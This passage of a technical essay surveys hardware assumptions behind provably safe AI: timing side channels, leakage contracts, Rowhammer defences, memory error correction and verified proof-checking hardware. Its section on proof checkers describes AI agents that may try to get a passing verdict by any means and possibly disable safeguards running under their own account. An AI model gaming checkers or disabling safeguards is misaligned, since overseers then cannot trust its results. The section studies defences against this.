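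A flush instruction also lets manufacturers disclose less, because they have to promise only its result. On older chips, software can imitate a flush by filling the cache with other data. But Sison's group found they could not verify this method without knowing the exact rule each cache uses to discard data, which manufacturers may not want to publish.

### How far the seL4 proof has got

A proof of time protection does not need to know how long any instruction takes. Let s be the visible state that a program can use and h the hidden state that can affect its speed. Heiser and colleagues assume that the time for each step is

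t = f(s, h)

where f is some fixed function that nobody has to describe. Suppose partitioning, flushing and padding ensure that S always starts its turn at the same time and with the same h, whatever T did. If s is also the same, then the first step takes the same time and leads to the same new state. The same argument applies to every later step. The verifiers can therefore prove a fact about timing by proving facts about state, which seL4's existing methods can handle.

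The argument assumes that the hardware offers enough ways to divide or flush hidden state, that these work correctly, and that they cover all the hidden state that influences timing. An undiscovered component would make the last assumption false, much as uncleared processor state undermined seL4's first confidentiality proof in 2012. But the proof does cover undiscovered attacks on known components. It treats everything the hardware can flush as a single block, so it holds whether an attacker exploits a cache or a branch predictor.

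*Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues) gave the first machine-checked definition of time protection and proved that a generic model of an operating system satisfies it. The model fixes the order of the domains and the length of their turns in advance. A device can interrupt only the domain it belongs to, because otherwise one domain could start a disk operation whose interrupt arrives during another's turn.

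The proof for seL4 itself is unfinished. Work stopped when a research grant ran out and restarted in 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* page. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reported on the proof's state that September. The team had originally planned to have the kernel's abstract specification record every memory address the kernel touched. This changed the recorded state in more than 125 places where existing proofs relied on it staying the same. More than 685 breakages remained after many repairs, so the team abandoned the plan.

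They now want to prove that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. In September 2026 they were still proving this for the abstract specification and had begun to extend the proof towards the C code. The first theorem will cover only domains that do not communicate.

Communication creates further leaks. Suppose the policy lets S send data to T through shared memory, but forbids any flow from T to S. T changes the cache when it reads the shared memory, and S can detect the change. Copying the data between separate areas closes this channel but adds about 19 to 34 per cent overhead per page of memory. The team is building a faster version with Cheshire's divisible cache, but has not yet verified it.

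### The objection that time cannot be allotted in advance

In an online exchange in 2023, a developer objected that time protection is useless for desktop computers. Time protection requires the operating system to fix each domain's share of processor time in advance, but on a desktop the user decides what runs. The developer's systems had to be able to give over 90 per cent of the processor to one domain, and then to another, without warning, which a fixed schedule could not do.

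Heiser agreed that strict scheduling is much too restrictive for general-purpose computing, although aircraft use it. But he said that full isolation requires it, "no if's, no but's". If a program can influence when the processor switches to another domain, it can send a message through the timing of the switch. He recommended that designers work out which boundaries in a system need protection and accept the restrictions only there. He conceded that he knew of no theory that would give any guarantee under a looser policy, and said that without one, security goes back to being ad hoc. He hoped to develop such a theory to isolate browser tabs from one another.

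The developer preferred processors that track data read during speculative execution and stop it from leaking. These would protect a server that handles encryption keys, for example, without requiring a fixed schedule. Heiser said this approach defends against one pattern of attack and gives no guarantee against unforeseen attacks.

The developer did agree that strict scheduling also makes sense for cloud servers that do not promise customers more processor time than they have. A sandbox for an AI agent could run on such a server, although other domains could not use the idle time in one domain's turn, and devices might wait tens or hundreds of milliseconds for a response.

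### Contracts that list what may leak

Time protection separates programs that share a machine, but it helps less when a server must use a secret key while outsiders time its replies. Programmers have long protected code that handles secrets with constant-time programming, in which secrets must not affect which instructions run, which memory addresses the program uses, or the inputs of any instruction whose duration depends on its inputs.

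These rules rest on an unwritten contract that nothing else affects timing. Spectre showed that speculative execution breaks this contract on modern processors. Even without speculation, programmers can be wrong about which instructions have a fixed duration. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) points out that the verified cryptographic library HACL* assumes multiplication takes a fixed time, but on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors it does not.

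Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, showed how to write such contracts down. A contract assigns a list of observations to each run of a program, such as the addresses that it reads. For a program p that starts in state σ, let K(p, σ) be the observations in the contract, and let H(p, σ) be what an attacker can observe on the chip. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program p and every pair of starting states σ and σ′,

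K(p, σ) = K(p, σ′) ⇒ H(p, σ) = H(p, σ′)

If two runs start with the same hidden state and look the same under the contract, they must also look the same to the attacker.

This condition ensures that secrecy proved for the software also holds on the hardware, which ordinary refinement does not always ensure. Suppose a programmer proves that K(p, σ) = K(p, σ′) whenever σ and σ′ differ only in their secrets. If the chip satisfies the contract, then H(p, σ) = H(p, σ′) too, so the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. The programmer and the chip's designers both work from the contract, so neither needs to know the details of the other's work.

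### A worked example with division

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) uses the example of a simple processor whose division unit takes one clock cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. The attacker can see when each instruction finishes. The table compares three possible contracts on two runs of a program that performs one division, 12 ÷ 1 in one run and 12 ÷ 3 in the other.

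| What the contract exposes | Observations in the two runs | Cycles on the chip | Does the chip satisfy the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number being divided | 12 and 12 | 1 and 32 | No |
| The divisor | 1 and 3 | 1 and 32 | Yes |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes and no | 1 and 32 | Yes |

The first contract fails because the two runs look the same under it but take different times. No pair of runs can break either of the other two contracts, because any two divisions that look the same under either one take the same time.

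A program that divides a secret by 7 is secure under both of the contracts that hold, since the divisor is always 7. A program that divides 100 by a secret number between 2 and 9 leaks nothing on this chip, because the division always takes 32 cycles. A programmer can prove this under the third contract but not under the second, which treats the whole divisor as exposed.

A contract can therefore be true of a chip without being useful. A contract that exposed every value in the machine would be true of any chip, but no program that handled secrets could be secure under it. At the other extreme, a contract that exposed nothing would make every program secure, but only a chip without side channels would satisfy it.

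### Dividing the work on Spectre

Guarnieri and colleagues applied this method to speculative execution. One of their contracts exposes the path a program takes and the memory addresses it accesses, as constant-time programming assumes. A simple processor without speculation satisfies this contract, but a modern one does not. In a Spectre attack, two runs of a program can differ only in a secret value stored past the end of a list. The runs look the same under the contract because a correct run never reads that value, but they leave different data in the cache.

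Another contract adds the path and addresses on mispredicted branches. The two runs now differ under the contract, so the chip no longer breaks it, even though the leak remains. The programmer is now responsible for preventing the leak.

A third contract allows hardware to leak every value that a program loads on its correct path, but nothing from mispredicted paths. It doesn't protect a program that works with its own secrets, but it suits a sandbox, which is meant to keep a program from learning data outside it. The researchers modelled several proposed hardware defences against Spectre and proved that they prevent leaks of data read only during speculation. On such hardware, a sandbox would need ordinary bounds checks but no special defences against speculation. Constant-time programs would still need extra protection. The proofs cover a simplified processor, so a manufacturer would have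 to show that an actual design behaves the same way.

### Proving that a design meets its contract

Verifiers with access to a processor's circuit-level design can check it against a contract. The tool LeaVe compares two copies of a processor. It assumes that both produce the same contract observations and tries to prove that the attacker also sees the same thing in both, for runs of any length. LeaVe has verified three small open-source RISC-V designs, including Ibex, a production-quality 32-bit processor.

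Someone still has to write the contract, but *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, LeaSyn, that automates much of this work. The user supplies a list of possible leaks, and LeaSyn selects those needed to explain a large set of test runs. It then searches for a leak that the selection misses. If it finds one, it adds it to the tests and selects again. When it finds no more, it uses LeaVe to prove that the contract is complete.

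Producing and proving a contract took less than 48 hours for each of six versions of three processor families. The simplest processors leaked only the path a program takes. The Ibex versions also leaked, for example, whether a divisor was zero and whether a memory address was aligned.

For five of the six, the attacker could distinguish over 99 per cent of the test pairs that the contract treated as different. For an Ibex with a tiny cache, the figure was only 58 per cent. That cache reveals only whether a program accesses the same address twice in a row. The list of possible leaks had no entry for this, so the tool had to treat whole addresses as leaked, which made the contract safe but stricter than necessary.

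Contracts are harder to verify for larger designs. By late 2026, researchers had verified contracts for a simple processor that runs instructions out of order, but according to Reineke, current methods cannot handle complex commercial cores. One tool works on BOOM, a more complex open-source design, but it only identifies instructions that are safe to use with secrets. It rules out every branch and memory access, even those that involve only public data. Reineke suggests that it might be better to design processors around a contract from the start. AI could also help supply the facts about a design that people still provide by hand, as it has helped with other proofs.

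Lau and colleagues found a leak missing from the usual constant-time contract when they tried to prove that a four-stage processor with branch prediction meets it. When a device interrupts the processor, the processor jumps to an address that software has stored in a special register. If that address depends on a secret, so does the path the program takes. An earlier verification of constant-time software had missed this leak because it considered only the instruction set. Lau and colleagues could complete their proof only after adding the leak to the contract.

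Their theorem covers timing from one clock cycle to the next. It leaves out power use and timing within a cycle, and it assumes an abstract model of memory in which response times may depend on addresses but not on the data stored there.

### Testing closed chips

Manufacturers keep the designs of most commercial processors secret, so outsiders cannot prove anything about the circuits, but they can test the finished chips. A tool called Revizor generates small programs and pairs of inputs and runs them on a processor. It looks for violations of the contract, which are pairs of inputs that should look the same to an attacker under the contract but don't.

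Revizor can find Spectre and several related leaks automatically. A later version generates inputs that are sure to match under the contract and skips programs that cause no visible speculation. Reineke reports that it found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Other researchers used the method to study exceptions, which occur when an instruction cannot finish normally, and found three more vulnerabilities. A similar tool, Scam-V, found a vulnerability in Arm's Cortex-A53.

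Designers can also run such tests before manufacture, when mistakes are still easy to correct. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies them to open designs. But a chip that passes may still break its contract.

### What the manufacturers promise

Manufacturers have begun to document some timing behaviour. Arm offers a data-independent timing mode (DIT), and Intel offers a similar one (DOIT). When software turns the mode on, the time certain listed instructions take does not depend on the data they process. RISC-V has proposed extensions, Zkt and Zvkt, under which a processor always runs the instructions they list this way.

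These promises resemble a contract, but they have gaps. Under Intel's mode and the RISC-V extensions, timing can still depend on addresses and on constants written into the instructions. None of the four promises rules out timing differences caused by speculative execution, so a programmer who follows the documentation might still be exposed to Spectre. According to Reineke, how to state these guarantees precisely is an open research question.

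### GoFetch and Hertzbleed

The GoFetch attack, published in 2024, shows how a contract can miss a leak. It exploits a prefetcher in Apple's M-series processors. Most prefetchers predict which data a program will need from the addresses it has used. This one also checks the data itself, and if a value resembles a memory address, it may load whatever is stored there. A program can follow every constant-time rule and still produce such values from a secret. The prefetcher then leaves traces in the cache that depend on the secret. GoFetch extracted keys from four cryptographic programs, two of which used methods designed to resist quantum computers.

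The constant-time rules don't cover data that a program only stores. A contract could include this leak, but it would have to treat the contents of memory as exposed, and little code that handles secrets would be secure under it. Turning the prefetcher off is more practical. Arm's timing mode does this on Apple's M3, and Apple tells developers of cryptographic software to use it. The mode doesn't turn the prefetcher off on the M1 and M2, so programmers have to disguise the secret values or run the code on cores without the prefetcher. Intel's mode turns off a comparable prefetcher in some Intel chips.

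Lau and colleagues' proof assumes that memory response times do not depend on stored data. A prefetcher like the one GoFetch exploits would violate that assumption, so the theorem would not apply to a memory system that has one. Time protection does not depend on how a prefetcher works, as long as the operating system can flush it and it affects only the current domain's share of the caches.

Hertzbleed, published in 2022, exploits a different omission. Modern processors lower their clock frequency when they use too much power, and power use depends slightly on the data they process. Two runs can therefore take the same number of clock cycles but different amounts of real time. Hertzbleed used this difference to extract a key remotely from a server running constant-time code.

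A proof based on clock cycle counts can't reveal this leak, because the chip's observations H in the condition above included the cycle in which each instruction finished, but not the length of a cycle. A flush wouldn't remove the leak, since no instruction can reset a chip's temperature. Intel and AMD published advice on protecting software but did not plan to change how their processors manage frequency. Users can prevent the leak in most cases by turning off automatic frequency boosts, but this slows the whole machine.

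Researchers have started to include power consumption in contracts, and have verified the Ibex processor against attackers who measure it. Extending this to clock frequency would require a model of how a chip's power management responds to the data it processes, and manufacturers keep many of those details confidential.

### Is the list of leaks converging?

A contract can list every timing leak for a single open design and a stated attacker. LeaSyn took 24 rounds to find a contract for the Ibex with a cache, and LeaVe then proved that the contract missed no leaks. Each round eliminates at least one candidate contract, so the search must end. At least for small processors and attackers who see only when instructions finish, this contradicts the strongest sceptical claim, that any list of timing leaks will be incomplete.

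There is little sign of convergence for commercial processors. Researchers have kept finding new leaks since 2018, partly because manufacturers keep adding optimisations. The instruction set allows new optimisations that leak, so a program that is secure on this year's chip may be insecure on next year's. A contract would forbid such optimisations, but only if manufacturers agreed to it.

Progress would be easier to judge from a contract that a manufacturer published and kept unchanged over several generations of chips, while outsiders with improving tools found fewer and fewer violations, than from the number of known attacks. That number rises when more people look, and many attacks exploit a component already known to leak. The contract would also have to remain useful, because a manufacturer could avoid violations by permitting more leakage in the contract. A proof that a fast commercial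 core satisfies its contract would be stronger evidence. The manufacturer could carry out the proof without publishing the design if outsiders had some way to check the result.

Such a proof would still depend on what it assumes an attacker can measure. Hertzbleed required only that the attacker measure time in seconds instead of cycles, with no new component. Designers can more easily limit an attacker's measurements in some settings than in others. For example, a program in a sandbox might have no access to an accurate clock or a power sensor, while someone who owns the machine can attach any instrument to it.

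The sandbox contract is the most relevant to AI of those that Guarnieri and colleagues describe, because it concerns only data that the confined program was never supposed to read. A prefetcher that acted on neighbouring data the program had not loaded could violate even this contract. All the verified designs are small general-purpose processors, whereas most large AI models run on graphics processors and other specialised chips. Guaranteeing that an AI system cannot learn secrets from its hardware would require contracts for those chips too.

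## Can memory faults be given a dependable bound?

A contract that limits what a chip may reveal is of little use if the chip's memory does not preserve stored data. Proofs about software running on memory vulnerable to Rowhammer need a dependable limit on the bit flips an attacker can cause. Omohundro expects physics to provide that limit, and this can be tested against the results of engineers who have built and attacked Rowhammer defences since 2014.

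### The falling threshold

A chip's Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of row activations (openings) that flips a bit in a nearby row before the memory refreshes that row. Lin and colleagues list published thresholds of 139,000 for DDR3, the type of memory in the 2014 study; 10,000 for its successor, DDR4; and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. Chips had reached the 4,800 threshold by 2020.

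The fall is somewhat smaller than it looks. The 2014 figure counts activations of a single row, while the 2020 figure counts activations of each of two rows, one on either side of the victim (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026, *From Fleet to Lab*). Counting both rows, the total fell from about 139,000 to about 9,600.

The threshold has since levelled off. Recent measurements of DDR5, the current standard for servers and desktops, range from 5,000 to 12,000 activations for each of the two rows, and the memory industry does not expect the threshold to fall below a few thousand. But a program can cause up to 620,000 activations in one bank, an independent section of a memory chip, before the memory has refreshed every row. An attacker can therefore cause far more activations than a flip requires, unless a defence prevents it.

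Much less is known about the memory in AI processors. Tests of HBM2, a stacked memory used in some of them, found a threshold of around 20,000. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had studied the problem in the newer HBM2e and HBM3, because no open test equipment existed for them.

### Target row refresh

Manufacturers' main defence in DDR4 and DDR5 is target row refresh (TRR). A circuit, usually inside the memory chip, looks for rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early, before they lose too much charge. It has room to track only a few rows at a time, and manufacturers keep its design secret.

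In 2020 an attack called TRRespass evaded this tracking in DDR4. A later attack, Blacksmith, evaded it using an automated search that required no knowledge of how the circuit worked. Intel's Cojocar and Leong point out in *Rowhammer: Whose Issue to Mitigate?* (2026) that outsiders can hardly validate a protection that is entirely inside the memory.

DDR5 chips contain versions of TRR with far fewer gaps. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) nevertheless flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 devices they tested. They used the flips to take full control of an ordinary desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that all 15 devices came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, though this does not mean that other makers' products are safe. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but slowed the computer by 8.4 per cent.

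Manufacturers had never published a theorem about TRR, so these attacks did not refute one, but they show that a defence can pass years of testing and still fail against people who search for its gaps. The evidence for the higher refresh rate has the same weakness, because it comes from tests in which that rate stopped one known attack.

### Counting every activation

A more principled defence is per-row activation counting (PRAC), which JEDEC, the industry's standards body, added to the DDR5 standard in April 2024. Every row has its own counter, so there is no small tracker for an attacker to overwhelm. *CnC-PRAC* (2025) explains the procedure. Each activation adds one to the row's counter. When a counter passes a set limit, the memory alerts the memory controller, the part of the processor that schedules memory accesses. The controller then issues commands that give the memory time to refresh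 the endangered rows.

Updating a counter at every activation takes time, even when nobody is attacking. Taneja and Qureshi measured an average slowdown of 8.4 per cent in simulation. *Loaded Dice* (2026) cites a test on a real computer that found only 1.3 per cent, but explains that the test's programs and hardware put less pressure on memory than a typical server does.

Adoption of PRAC has been slow. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that had it, and Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* reports that current DDR5 systems lack it. In July 2026, Cojocar and Leong still described it as an optional feature of DDR5. According to EEJournal, the standard for LPDDR6, the next low-power memory, includes PRAC. But older memory will remain in use for a long time, partly because large cloud companies now move modules from retired servers into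 new ones. Taneja and Qureshi expect some unprotected DDR5 to last more than a decade.

PRAC also creates a side channel. The pauses for extra refreshes depend on how programs use memory, so timing them from one program can reveal information about another. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) demonstrates this leak and proposes issuing the refreshes at fixed times instead, which reduces performance by 3.4 per cent for a threshold of 1,024. Time protection applies the same principle by padding every switch between programs to a fixed length. A proof that PRAC prevents flips would not reveal the leak, because ruling out timing leaks requires a different model.

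### What the proofs assume

Some defences do come with proofs. Their common premise can be written like this, where v is any row, T is the threshold and r is the range of the effect in rows:

a bit flips in v ⇒ some row within distance r of v received at least T activations since the last refresh of v

The designers then prove that their defence never lets the right-hand side happen. If the premise is true, no bit flips.

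*Scalable and Configurable Tracking for Any Rowhammer Threshold* (2023) gives a simple example, a tracker called START. It resets its counts every 64 milliseconds, but the memory refreshes different rows at different times, so the interval between two refreshes of a row can overlap two counting periods. START therefore refreshes a row's neighbours when the row's count reaches half the threshold. With a threshold of 4,800, a row can receive at most 2,399 activations before the reset and 2,399 after it without triggering a refresh, and the total of 4,798 is below the threshold. *BlockHammer* (2021) instead slows down accesses to a row that programs activate too quickly. Its designers proved that no possible distribution of activations over time exceeds the threshold within a refresh window.

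These arguments are sound and hold for every program an attacker could write. But T, r and the use of activation counts are all based on measurements of chips.

The threshold is hard to measure. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Read Disturbance*, repeatedly tested rows in 164 chips and found that a row's threshold changes unpredictably. In the worst case, a row's highest value was 3.5 times its lowest. One row showed its lowest value only after 94,467 measurements. Testing every row in a single bank that many times would take about 29 days, and the tester still could not rule out a lower value.

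Designers can allow for this by assuming a threshold below the lowest they have measured. Olgun and colleagues suggest a margin of more than 10 per cent, combined with error-correcting memory, but say they cannot guarantee that this would prevent every flip. Larger margins also reduce performance more. For one defence, the loss was 5.9 per cent with a 10 per cent margin and 45 per cent with a 50 per cent margin.

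Taneja and Qureshi prove that their design, FiRM-D, allows at most 2,993 activations when the threshold is 3,000. The proof leaves almost no margin, so the margin has to come from the choice of threshold. They chose 3,000, and the lowest recent figure for DDR5 is about 5,000. But if a DDR5 row varied as much as the worst row that Olgun and colleagues tested, a row with a measured threshold of 5,000 might flip at about 1,400 activations on another occasion.

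The range r is uncertain too. *Probabilistic Tracker Management Policies for Low-Cost and Scalable Rowhammer Mitigation* (2024) puts it at up to two rows, whereas START assumes one by default. The Half-Double attack exploited this longer reach to flip bits with far fewer activations. *ABACuS* (2023) describes a defence that refreshes every row within the assumed range and counts each refresh as another activation, because refreshing a row also opens it.

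A memory controller must also know which rows are neighbours. Cojocar and Leong explain that manufacturers scramble the order of rows inside a chip and replace defective rows with spares elsewhere. Two rows with consecutive addresses may therefore lie far apart, and the controller may refresh the wrong one. Intel has to study individual products and work with memory makers to learn how addresses map to physical positions.

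### RowPress and ColumnDisturb

Two later discoveries changed the form of the premise. In 2023 researchers described RowPress, in which an attacker keeps a row open for a long time instead of opening it many times. The open row disturbs its neighbours the whole time, so bits can flip after far fewer activations than the Rowhammer threshold. A defence that only counts activations would not detect this. According to *ColumnKeeper* (2026), every row in newer chips from one manufacturer is vulnerable, compared with about 60 per cent of rows in its older chips.

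Designers can repair the proofs by converting time into activations. *Loaded Dice* gives the formula

equivalent activations = (t_ON + t_PRE) / t_RC

where t_ON is how long the row stays open, t_PRE is the time needed to close it, and t_RC is the shortest permitted time between two activations in a bank. If t_RC is 46 nanoseconds and a row takes 460 nanoseconds to stay open and close, the defence counts ten activations instead of one. The old proof then works again with the new count, provided that keeping a row open for that long does no more damage than ten activations would. That is another claim about physics that someone has to test.

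ColumnDisturb is harder to accommodate. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this fault in 216 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips. It spreads through the bitlines, the shared wires that carry data out of the cells, so activating one row can disturb up to 3,072 others across three sections of the chip. Any defence that refreshes only the nearest few rows leaves most of the affected rows unprotected.

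In most of the tests, flips took longer to appear than the normal interval between refreshes, so normal refreshing would have prevented them. But several cells in one module flipped after 63.6 milliseconds, just under the standard interval of 64. The time to the first flip has also fallen as cells shrink, by up to a factor of five between chip generations.

Yüksel and colleagues calculated that refreshing all the memory often enough to prevent such flips in future chips would cut system throughput by 42.1 per cent and raise energy use by 67.5 per cent. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows would avoid about 70 per cent of the throughput loss. A proof for such a defence would need a much larger r and a limit based on time as well as activations.

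This record partly supports both Omohundro and Dickson. Mathematicians can bound what any possible program does to memory, as Omohundro hopes. But chip tests have led to several corrections in the assumed link between activations and bit flips in about ten years. In that sense the bound is still an estimate, as Dickson would say. Cojocar and Leong conclude that Rowhammer is "unlikely to be solved completely" and recommend several layers of defence.

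### What error-correcting memory guarantees

Error-correcting memory usually adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, chosen so that any two valid 72-bit words differ in at least four bits.

If one bit flips, the damaged word differs from the original in one place and from every other valid word in at least three, so the memory can restore the original. If two bits flip, the damaged word may be equally close to several valid words, so the memory can detect the error but not correct it. If three bits flip, the damaged word may be only one place away from a different valid word, and the memory may restore the wrong data. Four flips can turn one valid word into another, which leaves no detectable error.

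The guarantee therefore depends on how many bits flip in each word between checks. The data is correct if at most one flips, and the memory detects the error if at most two do. Random faults rarely exceed these limits. If each bit flipped independently with a probability of one in a billion between checks, the chance of three or more flips in a given word would be about 6 × 10⁻²³.

Rowhammer flips are not independent, because the same activations disturb many cells in the same row. *Loaded Dice* notes that modern chips can suffer several flips in one word. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) found that a code that corrects one error multiplied the number of activations before the first uncorrected flip by at most 2.78. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on error-correcting DDR3 and DDR4 memory. DDR5's on-die error correction (ECC) did not prevent the Phoenix attack, and the team behind the attack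 said it had proved that "on-die ECC does not stop RowHammer" (The Hacker News, 2025).

Google explains that designers never intended these codes as a security measure. Intel has developed a version that scrambles data with a secret key before storing it, which makes it harder for an attacker to choose bit flips that go undetected. Ordinary error correction is still worth having because it repairs most random faults and makes attacks more difficult. On graphics processors, it can reduce speed and usable memory, so some users turn it off.

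### Faults that nobody causes

A defective processor can also produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Error-correcting memory cannot detect a mistake made during a calculation, because it stores the wrong answer with check bits that match it.

In *Cores That Don't Count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few such defective processor cores per several thousand machines. The same year, Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, described a processor that returned 0 instead of 156 for the integer part of 1.1 to the power of 53. They found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Researchers at Alibaba later tested more than a million processors and found that about 3.6 in every 10,000 were faulty.

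AI training exposes the problem because it uses so many chips at once. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, or about one detected case per 3.5 million processor-hours. The true rate may be higher because some corruption may have gone undetected.

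These averages hide large differences between chips. A healthy processor may never make such an error, while a defective one may repeat the same error whenever it performs a certain calculation. Buyers can estimate how many defective chips a large group contains, but they can infer little from the group's average about the particular chip that runs a safety check.

### From a fault rate to a guarantee

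Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for what such faults do to a safety guarantee. Suppose a verifier has proved that an AI system meets its specification in the world model for n steps, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is, it is also right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². Each further step multiplies this probability by at least 1 − ε.

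| Chance of model error per step (ε) | Guarantee after a million steps | Guarantee after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 | Practically 0 |

A result of 0.37 is a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe, so it does not mean that the system will probably cause harm. The formula counts every error in the model as a possible failure, although many would be harmless.

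How small ε must be depends on what counts as a step. A one-gigahertz processor completes a billion clock cycles per second, so if a step is a clock cycle, even ε = 10⁻⁹ is far too high for a system that has to run for years.

If a step is one hour of work by one graphics processor, and Meta's detected cases are the only errors, then ε is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. One processor running for a year would take 8,760 steps, which gives a guarantee of 0.9975. For 16,384 processors, the guarantee falls to about 0.89 after one day.

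The formula does not require errors at different steps to be independent. But ε has to limit the chance of an error at each step, given any history in which the model has been right so far. A fleet-wide average may not provide this limit. On a processor with a known defect, for example, a program that keeps using the faulty circuit has a much higher chance of error than the average.

### When an attacker causes the fault

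An attacker makes this problem much worse. Suppose a memory chip flips a bit once in a billion steps when running programs that are not designed to cause flips. If an attacker can run a program that makes a flip almost certain, ε for that machine is close to 1 and the formula gives no useful guarantee. For the guarantee to hold against an attacker, ε must cover the worst program the attacker could choose.

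A probability can meet this standard if the defender supplies the randomness. In one of the earliest defences, PARA, the memory controller refreshes a row's neighbours with a small probability each time a program activates the row. Taneja and Qureshi set this probability at 1 in 150 for a threshold of 3,000. An attacker who uses the two rows beside a victim needs 6,000 activations without a single refresh of the victim. The chance of this is

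(1 − 1/150)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸

Even a continuous attack should succeed only about once in 10,000 years in each bank. This figure does not depend on how the attacker behaves, provided that the attacker cannot predict the random choices and the threshold is right.

Microsoft's Azure Cobalt 200 server processor uses a memory defence called Sigries, which shows how an average can mislead. Sigries tracks activations in normal use and switches to random refreshes when memory use looks dangerous. Its designers accepted that protection could lapse around the switch, but limited the lapse to an hour a year in each part of a bank. A fault at a random time would have about a 1 in 8,760 chance of falling within that hour.

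An attacker's activity influences when those lapses happen. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that someone who knew the design could cause a failure within about a second, compared with 13 years for a system that always used PARA. They estimated settings that Microsoft has not published, and they did not test the attack on a real machine. They add that a machine with this design would still be no more vulnerable than the many servers whose processors have no Rowhammer defence.

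Even PARA's guarantee depends on assumptions about the chip. Let δ be the chance that the assumed threshold or range is wrong in a way that an attacker can exploit. If an attacker is sure to exploit the mistake, the overall guarantee can be no better than 1 − δ, however well the defence works when the assumptions are true. With δ at one per cent, reducing ε from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ cannot raise the guarantee above 0.99. Nobody can reliably measure δ, because it depends partly on effects that nobody has discovered.

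Redundancy has a similar limit. Two components that each fail one time in a thousand will both fail one time in a million only if their failures are independent. If the second fails half the time when the first does, both fail one time in two thousand. Repeating a calculation on the same defective core may produce the same wrong answer twice, and an attacker who can flip bits in one copy of the data may be able to flip bits in another copy in similar memory.

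### A program that withstands a chosen bit flip

A designer can include bit flips in the formal model and prove that a program tolerates them, rather than try to prevent every flip. Thomas Dullien gave an early example in *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017).

Dullien's program stores secrets, each with a password, and reveals a secret only to someone who supplies its password. The attacker can use the program normally and can also flip any one bit of its stored data, once. Dullien compared two versions that behave identically when no bit flips.

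One version keeps its records in a linked list, where each record contains the memory address of the next. If a bit flips in one of these addresses, the program may follow it to the wrong place and treat other data as a record. Dullien showed that an attacker could exploit this to obtain secrets without their passwords.

The other version keeps the passwords and secrets in a simple table at fixed positions, with no stored addresses. Dullien proved that a flip gives the attacker no useful advantage here. A flip in a secret damages it without revealing it, and a flip in a password replaces one number unknown to the attacker with another. For a random 32-bit password, the chance of a correct guess is one in 2³² (about one in four billion) both before and after the flip.

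The proof doesn't require an estimate of how often bits flip, because it covers an attacker who can choose the worst possible bit. It also shows that two programs with the same specification can differ greatly in how they fail, which a proof that assumes perfect memory would not reveal. But it guarantees only secrecy, so an attacker can still destroy a stored secret, and it doesn't cover side channels.

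Dullien's theorem allows a single bit flip anywhere in memory, while Berger and Naseredini's later theorem about Rowhammer allows any number of flips within a limited region. Applying either theorem to a real computer requires showing that the flips in its memory stay within that theorem's limit. Lin and colleagues flipped eight bits in the memory of a single graphics card, so a program on that card would need either hardware that reliably prevents all but one flip or a new proof that tolerates several.

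## Can the hardware that checks proofs be verified and sealed against tampering?

A gatekeeper that checks an AI's proofs runs on a chip, and an attacker who can make that chip accept a false proof can bypass the check. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the core of their plan's security rests on "the hardware that checks proofs". They want its design to be provably safe against specified levels of attack, and they consider tamper detection critical. Engineers would therefore have to prove the design correct and also protect the finished device from people with physical access to it.

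The checking program is easier to verify than the hardware it runs on. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes programs that check certificates from untrusted solvers. AI agents wrote these checkers and proved them correct. The design assumes that agents may try to obtain a passing verdict by any means. A checker may reject a correct certificate, but it should never accept a wrong one. However, the threat model excludes attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the machine that builds the software. Some of the safeguards also run under the agents' user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

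### A proof checker on a verified processor

*Building Verified Hardware and Verified Stacks in HOL* (Lööw, 2021) describes a small version of what Tegmark and Omohundro want. Lööw designed a simple processor called Silver and proved that its circuit-level design carries out its instruction set correctly. Lööw and colleagues then ran several verified programs on it, including a proof checker. For each program, a theorem connects the program's specification to the circuit. Users have to trust the specification, the formal meaning of the circuit language and the theorem prover, but not the layers in between.

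The team ran Silver on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture. Unverified tools translated the design into a configuration for the chip. Lööw later wrote a verified tool for part of this translation, but it did not yet support enough of the circuit language to handle Silver. Other unverified tools still had to position the circuit on the chip and connect its parts. Silver was also slow, taking hours to compile programs that a laptop compiled almost immediately.

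### Security devices proved down to the clock cycle

A device that only checks proofs may have no secrets, but if it has to send its verdicts to other machines, it needs a secret key to sign them. Hardware security modules do this kind of work. They are small computers that store a key and use it for one task, such as signing certificates.

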